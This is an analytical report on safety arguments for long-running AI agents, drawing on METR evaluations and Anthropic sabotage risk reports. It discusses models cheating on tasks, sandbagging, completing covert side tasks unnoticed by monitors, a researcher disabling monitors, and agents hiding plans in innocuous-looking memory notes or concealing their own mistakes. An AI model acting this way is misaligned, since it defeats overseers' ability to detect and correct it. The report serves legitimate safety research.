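One of METR's checks gives a rough idea of what many attempts can add. To see how long a horizon its tasks could measure, METR scored a hypothetical "composite" agent that matched the best real agent on each task. The composite had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks METR had identified as problematic. METR warns that this is biased upwards, since it selects the luckiest agent after the fact and may include runs that cheated. METR doesn't think anyone could build an agent that did nearly this well with only one attempt per task. But attackers who can tell when an attack has worked may not be limited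 to one attempt.

The check also showed that the 20-hour ceiling was higher than even the composite's score, so METR might not have been able to tell from its own tasks whether a later model had reached it.

### What else the conclusion depended on

Much of the evidence came from OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a new "assurance checklist" made METR more confident in its GPT-5 results. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published the assumptions it had asked OpenAI about: that training hadn't encouraged the model to hide relevant information, that the model wasn't much better than earlier models at sandbagging or tampering with tests, that METR's results agreed with OpenAI's own evidence, and that the model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage OpenAI's safety or security work. Confidential information from OpenAI also supported the 20-hour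 ceiling. METR accepted these assurances without independently verifying them.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the report. METR said their review changed none of its conclusions but warned readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

METR allowed the model 32 million tokens per attempt, more than in any earlier evaluation, and found that going beyond 5 million helped only modestly, so the token limit probably didn't hide much ability. METR also counted 14 runs that looked successful as failures because the model had cheated. If it had counted them as successes and removed the seven problematic tasks, the horizon would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper confidence limit of 17.4 hours. METR wrote that this "still seems far from concerning", though the upper limit is close to the ceiling it had projected for six months later.

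METR's checks on GPT-5 didn't include memory between attempts. METR tried OpenAI's Codex software and a simpler harness that automatically condensed earlier work, and the model seemed to do worse with both than with METR's usual harness. Condensing helps an agent get through one long attempt, so these results don't show what the agent could do with notes from twenty earlier attempts. OpenAI had assured METR that it had shared any internal tools known to improve performance drastically, which should have covered a powerful memory system if OpenAI had one.

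METR's conclusion also assumed "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". Under this condition, a model that updated its weights during use would clearly need a new assessment. It is less clear whether an agent that gets a folder for its notes would need one too. A moderate benefit from the folder could still leave the agent's time horizon below 20 hours. Notes would have to lengthen the measured horizon more than sevenfold to bring it to 20 hours, but METR's worst case for April would reach that level if notes lengthened it by only about half.

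### After the tasks ran out

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this made the estimates for recent models considerably tighter. But *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), which a METR staff member wrote in a personal capacity, reported that the best models could now reliably do all but perhaps a dozen of the tasks. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an upper confidence limit of about 60 hours. METR's ceiling had applied to OpenAI's models, so this didn't prove the forecast wrong, but METR could no longer use these tasks to show that a leading model's time horizon was below 20 hours.

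The true figure may well be lower than 12 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that errors in the human completion times for tasks tend to inflate the horizons of the most capable models. One correction would lower the estimates by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Leaving out publicly available tasks reduced the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%. This is mildly reassuring, but an inability argument depends on the highest horizon the evidence allows, which was still very high.

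Harder tasks are an obvious remedy but an expensive one. The METR staff member calculated that fifty new 32-hour tasks, each done by two people for comparison, would require 3,200 hours of specialist work. That could easily cost more than a million dollars, and AI models might master the tasks before the benchmark was ready. The staff member expected that by mid-2027, if progress continued at the same rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities.

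The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that real jobs, unlike METR's tasks, are often connected to other jobs and involve other people. Longer tasks wouldn't remove this difference. In 2025 the difference gave METR's low-risk conclusion a margin of safety, because agents did worse in real settings than on METR's tasks. That margin would shrink if agents learned from the surrounding work over several weeks, and a set of separate tasks wouldn't measure such learning.

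In the same post, the METR staff member considers other sources of evidence. Experiments that measure how much AI helps people can take months, and a newer model may be out by then. Developers could survey their own researchers, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6, but outsiders might not trust the answers. Independent assessors could get access to confidential information inside the companies. More fundamentally, the staff member argues that all these methods are meant to find an upper limit low enough to be reassuring, and that an accurate measurement won't provide one if models become dangerous.

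METR has since moved towards independent assessment. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced regular reviews, with AI companies, of the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first review, which covered four weeks in February and March 2026. It concerned the agents that these companies use internally (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). METR also continued to evaluate individual models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

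The assessment no longer relied on inability alone. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) summarises its finding that the companies' agents could plausibly start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they would run without permission, so much of the assessment depended on whether the companies would notice. A METR researcher playing a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that disabling or fooling the monitors would be very hard for current models.

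This is a control argument, but it includes the inability claim that a model can't plan such an attack without writing down something a monitor would recognise. For an agent that works over many sessions, the monitor would also have to read the notes the agent saves and connect them with what the agent does days later.

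## Anthropic's risk reports from Claude Opus 4 onward

Anthropic has published safety arguments about the risk of sabotage by its own models. Sabotage here means that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model doing safety research might falsify a result so that the company trusts a safeguard that doesn't work. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept concluding that the risk was very low, but its reasons changed as the models took on longer work.

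### Three claims about Claude Opus 4

In a pilot report finished in October 2025, Anthropic (2025) made three general claims about Claude Opus 4:

- It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially agentic tasks that need more than tens of minutes of autonomous work.
- On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next, though it may still misbehave in rare, isolated contexts.

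The claim about unreliability includes an explicit, roughly quantified capability bound. Besides formal tests, Anthropic cited everyday mistakes, including that Opus 4 sometimes got two-digit arithmetic wrong and had tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. A model that makes mistakes this often would struggle to carry out a sabotage plan with many steps.

The claim about concealment also uses the capability bound, though without a number. Part of the evidence came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model gets an ordinary job and a harmful side task, and has to finish the side task without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing before acting, it couldn't stop itself from mentioning the side task. Anthropic also expected that a model that kept attempting difficult sabotage would fail visibly often enough for staff to notice. Here a large number of runs helps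 the developer. If a monitor has a 10% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one in fifty is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

This doesn't help against a model that needs only one attempt. Anthropic accepted that its evidence gave strong reassurance about long, reliable, hidden plans and weaker reassurance about one-off actions.

The claim about goals assumes that the model carries no state between contexts, but only partly states this premise. Anthropic didn't expect sabotage that would require the model to coordinate subtle actions "across many unconnected contexts". This is reasonable if the contexts are unconnected, because a bad goal that Opus 4 picks up in one strange conversation then disappears when the conversation ends. None of the three claims mentions stored memory, which would connect the contexts.

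In early tests with simulated users who had serious delusions, Opus 4 tended to push back kindly at the start of the conversation, which Anthropic found encouraging. A larger investigation found that the model became less reliable as the conversation went on and the user kept insisting. Anthropic introduced countermeasures and judged the behaviour irrelevant to sabotage, which is probably right. But testers who had looked mainly at the start of conversations had misjudged how the model behaved later in them.

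In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted the overall conclusion and the claim about unreliability, and mostly accepted the claims about concealment and goals. It thought the limit of tens of minutes depended partly on how much someone was willing to spend. With very expensive software around it, such as a system that takes a vote among a thousand answers, Opus 4 might reliably do many hour-long programming tasks. METR considered even that far below what sabotage would require, so the conclusion didn't depend on the exact limit.

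Anthropic had said that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks, and METR also suggested specifying how long a task would have to be for concealment to fail. Anthropic had argued that a model could hardly fake unreliability after so much training to make it reliable. METR raised the concern that if this training used mostly short tasks, the model might still be able to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on long ones.

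METR's main disagreement concerned goals that a model could act on almost by instinct, without writing anything down. This possibility was harder to dismiss because Anthropic admitted that its training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning. Staff had misunderstood one another about this, and the confusion came to light only when METR asked. Anthropic moved away from the practice in newer models. METR's list of significant issues shrank from six to three over the review, partly because Anthropic revised the text.

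### From tens of minutes to a week

By February 2026, the limit of tens of minutes was out of date. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 describes a model that was highly capable, though not fully reliable, at a wide range of tasks that take a specialist hours. It makes four general claims:

- Anthropic's current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous coherent goals, meaning goals that it pursues across a wide range of ordinary situations.
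- Anthropic's tests and monitoring found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
- Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult while monitoring and security measures are in place.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a company-wide assessment also from February, repeats the four claims.

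The claim that tests found no dangerous goals applies to a model that has been working for weeks only under the unstated premise that the model carries no state forward. Anthropic argues that test results hold in deployment because earlier models' behaviour hadn't changed in major ways between the two. This is good evidence for the ways people used those models, but weaker evidence for much longer jobs.

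Unreliability now mainly supported the claim about hiding goals. Opus 4.6 still made mistakes with dates, ignored tools it had and deleted files by accident. Anthropic treated this as indirect evidence that the model couldn't keep a hidden goal out of sight through many tests and large numbers of monitored interactions. That asks less of the evidence than the pilot did. A model might be able to complete a long piece of sabotage and still give itself away somewhere else. On SHADE-Arena, Opus 4.6 completed the side task unnoticed 18% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning. If its attempts were independent, it would succeed five times in a row only about once in 5,000 tries. (Anthropic later told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true rate was probably lower.)

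Anthropic's claim about long-term planning still used limits on the model's capability to bound the harm it could do, but the evidence for those limits was thinner. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy, so they couldn't show what it was unable to do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of sixteen employees. None believed that better software around the model could make it a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They reported that it couldn't manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguities by itself and struggled to revise its ideas when it got new information.

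One result showed how much the bound depended on the software around the model. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to speed up a piece of low-level code, and treated a 300-fold speed-up as equal to forty hours of expert work. The model reached a 427-fold speed-up with a new scaffold, more than double its result in the standard set-up. Anthropic acknowledged that its case for ruling out dangerous autonomy was "more tenuous than for any previous model".

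METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low, but finds little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do alone. Of the sixteen employees, three had at first thought the replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible. All five changed their minds after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR couldn't tell how much pressure they had felt. The sample was also very small. Even if Anthropic had picked the sixteen at random and none had said yes, up to about a sixth of the staff could still have said yes, at 95% confidence.

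METR wanted falsifiable claims, such as a list of long tasks that the model would fail. It also wanted a more rigorous test than a survey, which it thought was still feasible. It marked its agreement with the claim about hiding goals as "uncertain", because Opus 4.6 might recognise artificial scenarios and because others had found misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR said it was more confident in the overall conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that isn't available on the day of release.

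Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions and revised its report in early March. METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that the report didn't explain clearly enough what abilities sabotage requires. But the final review still lists weak evidence about the model's upper limits as one of its two major objections.

METR was harsher about a separate part of the company-wide report, where Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate research. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It criticised the size, wording and coarse answer options of Anthropic's survey, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially, and dangerously, long before automating all of it. METR accepted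 the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to change the public text.

### The length and content of training tasks

Anthropic's claim about its training methods comes closest to the argument from per-episode reward. Anthropic worries that complex reinforcement learning might directly reward a model for seeking power, and says it avoids "the ultra-long-horizon or real-world-facing tasks" that could do this. In the company-wide report, it says more firmly that it doesn't use such tasks. Anthropic thus makes the length of training episodes an explicit condition of its argument, but it gives no number, so an outsider couldn't check whether episodes of a day, a week or a month would break that condition.

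Anthropic also bases its reasoning on the content of its training environments, which it describes as too narrow to reward power-seeking significantly. It admits that it has no crisp definition of "narrow". To test this, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 its training code and asked it to score each environment from 0 to 100 on whether the task encouraged the model to pursue effects far beyond the task, and on whether gaining resources or influence would help it earn reward. No environment scored above 18, and some mathematics problems scored highest.

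The scoring instructions don't include task length, so a month spent proving a theorem on an isolated computer could score close to zero, while ten minutes of trading with a real bank account could score high. Content is probably the better thing to check. For instance, a scorer would have a good chance of noticing that extra influence would be useful to the agent rewarded for its shop's sales figures. But the instructions don't state the reward bound itself, and they don't cover whether credit can pass from one episode to the next or whether Anthropic selects among trained models by later results.

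METR thought the instructions should include a more explicit question about what the scoring function rewards. It learned that the scan had failed on 4% of environments, but a basic human review of these reassured it. It also thought the claim about training incentives didn't fit well with the model's behavior. While measuring time horizons, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it hadn't checked the two models in the same way. Cheating to pass a task is very different from a coherent plan to gain power, and METR counted the cheating as only weak evidence of misaligned goals.

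Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview treats long tasks differently. It lists rewarding "long-horizon planning and deep consequentialist reasoning" among the ways training might go wrong. In theory, a model trained this way could start to seek power once deployed, even if training had rewarded only harmless outcomes. Carlsmith had a similar hunch about models trained to care about outcomes over a month.

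Anthropic counts this as a problem that nobody can detect by inspecting the training data, because each example may look harmless while the whole set teaches the wrong lesson. A scan that scores environments separately has the same limitation. Anthropic still thought the risk was relatively low because it found no environments likely to encourage power-seeking. It also expected misbehaviour from such sources to be inconsistent across contexts, and so less dangerous, at least at current levels of ability. In its main account of the training, Anthropic no longer relies on having avoided ultra-long tasks.

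### Plans that the model has to write down

The February report dealt with memory in its claim about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had measured how well Opus 4.6 solved mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. Its 50% time horizon on these problems was about 2.4 minutes, or 3.3 minutes when the prompt repeated each problem five times. METR's 12-hour estimate for the same model was for software tasks, with reasoning allowed. Anthropic concluded that the model was probably too weak to "frequently and consistently rederive a complex plan for sabotage" without visible reasoning.

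A stateless model has to "rederive" its plan in every run, which gives a monitor another chance to catch it each time. A model with a memory file could work out the plan once and write it down. Anthropic answers that people or monitors could read what it wrote. Anthropic expects, "without direct evidence", that Opus 4.6 doesn't generally hide coded messages in its output, and says the same limit probably holds in sessions that use memory, summaries of earlier work or subagents (helper copies of the model). Anthropic has therefore replaced the premise that the model carries nothing between runs with the weaker premise that any dangerous plan it carries forward will be in plain text that somebody reads.

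The report makes the same argument about information that spreads. Suppose that something Opus 4.6 encounters during a coding job triggers harmful behaviour. Anthropic thinks the model is very unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe within a single context window, so the model would have to pass its aims on. It could do this through code, internal messages or posts that it asks people to make, all of which are plain text. If a large piece of this text reached hundreds of copies over a few days, an employee would probably see it. Most routes to catastrophe take at least a few days to become irreversible, so Anthropic would probably have time to stop the spread.

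This is Anthropic's most explicit statement about work across sessions, and it is a fairly good argument against a plan that needs hundreds of copies. It is weaker against one agent that keeps its own notes for three weeks. The notes don't have to spread, and perhaps only one busy person ever opens them. They also may not look like a plan. The agent could write "keep the old export script, finance still uses it" and leave out its real reason for wanting it. Someone who read that line would have to connect it with what the agent did a week later to see its purpose.

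METR raised a separate concern that a message that triggers misbehaviour in one copy of a model might also work on the AI monitor that reads it, so the monitor could fail when it was needed. In its first review, METR had also objected that the argument about spreading held inside Anthropic but not among outside customers. It dropped this objection after Anthropic revised the report.

Several of the more specific arguments also rely on the premise that no state carries over between episodes. Anthropic sorts routes to catastrophe by how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest action would be. If a route requires frequent misbehaviour "in independent contexts", Anthropic reasons that the model would need a consistent goal, which its tests would probably have found. For example, one transcript can't hold enough bad data to corrupt a later model's training, so a single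 lapse wouldn't be enough unless the model also did something like planting instructions in a widely used internal tool. A memory file that an agent reads at the start of every session could similarly let one lapse influence many sessions of that agent's own work.

Longer operations also have a disadvantage for the model. Anthropic notes that an unauthorised copy running for a long time would have to deal with safeguards that the company hadn't planned when the copy started.

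The report ends with a list of events that would cast doubt on its conclusions. One is a new model trained on at least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes. Making episodes ten times as long wouldn't trigger this condition by itself, because it sets no limit on their length. The list doesn't include giving Opus 4.6 a persistent memory or letting it work for longer. A memory system could call the conclusions into question if it more than halved the model's failure rate on the sabotage tests, but someone would first have to run those tests with the memory in place.

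### Giving up general inability for Mythos Preview

With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic stopped arguing that the model was generally unable to carry out the sabotage. Mythos Preview could do many tasks that take a specialist hours or days, though not with full reliability, and Anthropic's staff supervised it less than they had earlier models. Anthropic thought the model might be able to do everything the sabotage scenarios required if it had enough computing power, "no monitoring, and the ability to fail and iterate".

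In its risk report for Mythos Preview, Anthropic drops the four numbered claims and instead asks how likely the model is to attempt sabotage, and how likely an attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. Anthropic still treats experience with earlier models as evidence on the first question, but gives it less weight because the jump in ability was larger than between previous releases. METR had already doubted that the behaviour of Opus 4.5 gave much assurance about Opus 4.6. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but higher than for previous models.

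Anthropic still makes a narrower inability argument, that Mythos Preview couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage in secret and without practice. Anthropic looks for limits on the model's ability to reason without writing anything down, keep a secret, and choose the right moment to act. The capability bound therefore now concerns how much the model can do before someone notices, rather than how long a task it can finish.

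In SHADE-Arena runs with long written reasoning, Mythos Preview finished the side task unnoticed about 3.8% of the time, which no earlier model had done at all. Anthropic also gave models a password, told them never to reveal it, and had another AI try to extract it over many turns. None of the recent models reliably kept the password secret in long conversations. Longer work can therefore make concealment harder by giving a model more opportunities to slip. But in the password test another AI kept asking, and an agent working alone on a three-week job may not face that kind of questioning.

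To test whether Mythos Preview could choose when to act, Anthropic told it to attempt only side tasks that it was confident of completing unnoticed. With the best prompt, it attempted only one SHADE-Arena task and succeeded about 35% of the time. The same prompt lowered its success rate in a second test environment, so Anthropic found no reliable ability to pick good opportunities.

A model could also avoid detection by misbehaving very rarely. Suppose that it does so in one run out of 10,000. The chance that a thousand test runs all look clean is

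0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%,

while a hundred thousand runs in use would almost certainly include at least one bad one. To follow this strategy, a stateless model needs some source of randomness, because otherwise every copy in the same situation tends to make the same choice. In the pilot, Opus 4 had done extremely badly on a related test in the conditions most like real use. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had so little confidence in its prompting that it didn't rely on the result. By April, Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could act at a chosen low rate when the prompt contained an obvious random number and suggested how to use it. Mythos Preview was worse at this. In more realistic settings, all the models stopped performing the rare action altogether.

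An agent with memory wouldn't need randomness, because it could count its sessions in a file and wait. Memory matters even more to Anthropic's condition that the model can't "fail and iterate", because an agent with memory can record why an attempt failed and use that when it tries again. Anthropic's remaining inability claim applies to such an agent only if somebody notices an early failure and stops it.

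A training error also weakened the claims about visible reasoning. In its Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic had said that it didn't directly train models to make their reasoning look a particular way. In April, it disclosed that a technical error had given the software that computes rewards access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error also affected Opus 4.6's training. Anthropic didn't know how much this had changed either model's reasoning, but thought it might have made Mythos Preview somewhat better at reasoning covertly or keeping secrets.

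### Goals that last beyond one context

In the later reports, Anthropic developed the pilot's claim about goals that are "stable across interactions" into a distinction between two kinds of misalignment. A *coherently* misaligned model has much the same bad goal in most situations, while a *context-dependent* one is misaligned only in a narrow set of them. Anthropic's tests are better at finding coherent misalignment, because almost any test has a chance of revealing it. A model that misbehaves in response to one rare kind of prompt may behave well on all other prompts without concealing anything.

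Anthropic considers the coherent kind more dangerous, partly because such a model can take a small action in one context to make a larger one possible later. A context-dependent model could do this only if the same trigger were present in many contexts, or if the bad behaviour had significant control over what the model sees in later ones. Anthropic thus treats the premise that no state carries over as a condition that can fail. It could fail for any agent that writes its own notes, since the agent sees those notes next time.

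To test its auditors on something close to this, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code, but only after it had worked across several contexts with the same memory file. An auditor who started every test with an empty file would see only normal code. Anthropic hadn't trained the model to avoid mentioning the behaviour in unfamiliar situations, a weakness that an auditor could exploit.

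## Clean test runs as evidence about weeks of deployment

Once Anthropic could no longer argue that Claude Mythos Preview was unable to do serious harm, it based its safety case partly on how the model and its predecessors had behaved. Clymer and colleagues call this a trustworthiness argument. The developer first shows that the system maintained some safety property, such as never seriously disobeying the developer's rules, in a wide variety of reliable tests. It then argues that the system will maintain that property throughout the deployment window.

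Clymer and colleagues describe two ways the second step can fail. First, testers may never come across a rare input that triggers catastrophic behaviour, but it may well appear among the far larger number of inputs in use. Second, conditions in use can differ systematically from those in the tests, a problem known as distribution shift. One of their examples is the "drifter", a system whose preferences change subtly as it runs for longer, so that a brief evaluation wouldn't reveal the change. An agent that works for three weeks is exposed to both problems.

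### What a clean record rules out

If test runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Ten thousand clean one-hour runs are therefore compatible with any failure rate from zero to 0.03% per run.

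Three weeks contain 504 hours. If the agent fails at a constant 0.03% per hour, the chance of at least one failure in three weeks is

1 − (1 − 0.0003)^504 ≈ 14%.

At that rate, a company with a hundred such agents should expect about fourteen to fail at least once. To lower the three-week bound to 1%, the developer would need about 150,000 hours of testing without a failure.

These figures hold only if testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n, and the three-week figure rises to 26%. That figure could be much higher if the model hides its failures.

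Clymer and colleagues suggest dealing with rare failures through redundancy, as car makers do when they fit independent brakes to each wheel. A second AI could check the agent's actions, so that both would have to fail at once. If the checker independently missed 1% of failures, the 14% would drop to about 0.15%. But one message could mislead both AIs, as METR warned about AI monitors.

Applying the 14% bound to a single 504-hour job requires assuming that the agent is as likely to fail in hour 300 as in hour 1. No assumption about how risk changes over time is needed if the 504 hours are separate one-hour jobs that resemble the tests.

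### A failure rate that changes during the run

A simple way to drop that assumption is to let the accumulated risk grow as t^k, where t is the time in hours. The failure rate falls during the run if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. With the same 0.03% risk in the first hour, the chance of at least one failure in three weeks is

1 − exp(−0.0003 × 504^k).

This gives 1.2% for k = 0.6, 14% for k = 1 and 97% for k = 1.5. The one-hour tests can't distinguish between these cases, because all three give the same percentage for the first hour.

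The closest evidence about k concerns agents that fail to complete a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a constant failure rate, reasoning that a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt. An agent that had worked for a week without failing would be as likely to fail in the next hour as one that had just started. Ord gave up this hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted curves of the t^k kind to METR's data and found that k was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

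A falling failure rate would be good news for long runs, but Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that fits to METR's data can't show what happens within a task. The data compare short tasks with different, longer ones. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate seem to fall even if it is constant within each task.

The same thing can happen in deployment. Suppose 99% of an agent's jobs carry no risk and the other 1% have a failure rate of 3% per hour. The average risk in the first hour is again 0.03%. Over three weeks, nearly all the risky jobs fail and none of the others do, so about 1% of all jobs fail. The average hourly failure rate falls because the risky jobs fail early and drop out, even though no agent becomes safer by working longer.

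Zhao tries to separate the two explanations by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate were constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be about as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task. For the leading models in METR's data, succeeding twice was typically only as hard as succeeding once at a task of 1.3 or 1.4 hours. In Zhao's model, this means the failure rate rises as the task goes on.

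The result is fragile, since it disappeared for all ten leading models in METR's newer data when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The result could also mean that longer tasks are harder for AI than their human times suggest. Zhao, who relied heavily on AI assistants for the mathematics, says settling the matter would require testing the same task at several lengths.

Task completion doesn't directly measure misconduct, since an agent can break a rule and still finish its task. Testers could measure misconduct by recording when each agent first breaks a rule and estimating the rate of first violations for each stage of the run. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this method for failures in episodes of twenty steps.

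### Situations that a fresh run never reaches

Let p_t be the chance of a failure in hour t if there has been none before. The chance of at least one failure in three weeks is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₅₀₄).

Ten thousand fresh one-hour runs give 10,000 observations of p₁ and none of the other 503 terms, which depend on situations the agent reaches only through its own earlier choices.

For example, an agent might spend three weeks moving a company's billing records to a new system. In the first hour it reads documentation and has little to hide. On day 12, after repeatedly telling the manager that everything is on schedule, it discovers that a script it wrote on day 2 has corrupted thousands of invoices. It can report the mistake or quietly patch over it. A one-hour test that starts with the documentation wouldn't include this choice.

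Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that a model's history can strongly affect whether it keeps to its goal. They told agents in a simulated hedge fund to maximise profit, while messages from others pressed them to cut emissions instead. Starting fresh, every model tested except the older GPT-4o-mini stuck to profit for thirty steps, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then gave the other models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

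A model can also get stuck in a pattern set by its own earlier actions. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for fifteen steps, then told it to minimise emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Each experiment used only ten random variations, and when the researchers tried a simulated emergency room, they found that the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting. Still, a clean thirty-step test didn't guarantee that a model would behave well from a bad starting point.

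Much longer runs can go wrong without any outside pressure. In Vending-Bench, agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a "meltdown" loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the context window was.

Chen and colleagues also describe how an agent can lose its safety instructions during a long run. When a harness compresses the earlier part of the run, it keeps what seems useful for the task. If a rule against contacting customers had no bearing on the first week's work, the summary may leave it out. The agent would then work through the second week without a rule it had followed in every test. OpenAI has had a long-running model fail in ways that the company's evaluations missed.

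Other agents can change the conditions too. In the simulated societies of *Emergence World* (2026), some agents followed the rules among copies of the same model but behaved differently after long contact with agents built on other models.

### The same models on short and long runs

In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of conversation length by giving thirteen models the same set-ups with different turn limits. An AI playing the user tried to get the agent to break the rules of a simulated workplace, for instance by claiming that a manager had already approved a transfer of customer data. Full runs averaged about fifteen turns. The table shows how often four of the models did something the rules prohibited.

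| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% |

First-turn results predicted failures over the full run poorly. GPT-4o failed on the first turn 5% of the time. If that rate had held on every turn, it would have failed in about 54% of fifteen-turn runs, more than twice the actual share. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 had no failures in one-turn tests but did fail in some full runs.

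The slowdown for the weaker models could arise because a model fails quickly in some set-ups and hardly ever in others. Results from repeated attempts support this explanation. GPT-4o failed in 23% of set-ups on one attempt and in 42% within five attempts. If each attempt had carried an independent 23% chance of failure in every set-up, it would have failed in about 73% within five.

The simulated user adapted to each answer, so longer runs gave it more opportunities to find an approach that worked. This could explain the increase with length even if agents don't get worse as they go on. When Asif and colleagues hid the agent's previous response from the simulated user, Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 1% of runs instead of 4%. An agent working alone on a three-week job may have no user adapting to its answers.

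Even very short runs can reveal many failures. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested twelve agents in runs of at most four turns, and an AI judge rated 47.1% of the runs unsafe on average. The share was above 60% in scenarios about instability over many steps. Asif and colleagues show that extra turns can reveal more failures, but fifteen turns are far too few to estimate how the failure rate changes over weeks.

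### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to get more information from clean tests. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may still answer it one time in a thousand. They call the probability of a harmful answer the request's *elicitation probability*. They estimate it for each request in a small test set, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer.

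They then look at the requests with the highest probabilities. Each probability p is converted to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which increases with p. If ψ_n is the score that one request in n exceeds, the theory of extreme values suggests that, for large n, the scores should roughly follow a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ_n + b.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line to a larger n. This lets them test 900 requests and predict how dangerous the worst of 90,000 will be. At that scale, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

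They also tried the method on power-seeking and self-preservation. They put Claude 3.5 Sonnet in many assistant roles and asked it multiple-choice questions about what it would do. Their forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average. As they point out, answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does in more open-ended situations.

The method could improve on the 3/n bound for a chatbot that answers a million separate questions, because it uses how close the model came to failing. But Jones and colleagues tested it only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, and they assumed the later requests would be of the same kind as the earlier ones. The tenth day of a job differs in kind from the first hour, so extrapolating to more first hours wouldn't help estimate the risk of failure on the tenth day.

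A developer could instead treat a whole three-week job as one request. Estimating its elicitation probability from a hundred attempts would take 50,400 hours, and the method needs such estimates for many jobs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate small probabilities for individual requests, which could be used in these forecasts, but the developer would still need to know what situations the agent will reach.

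### Longer tests and tests that start mid-run

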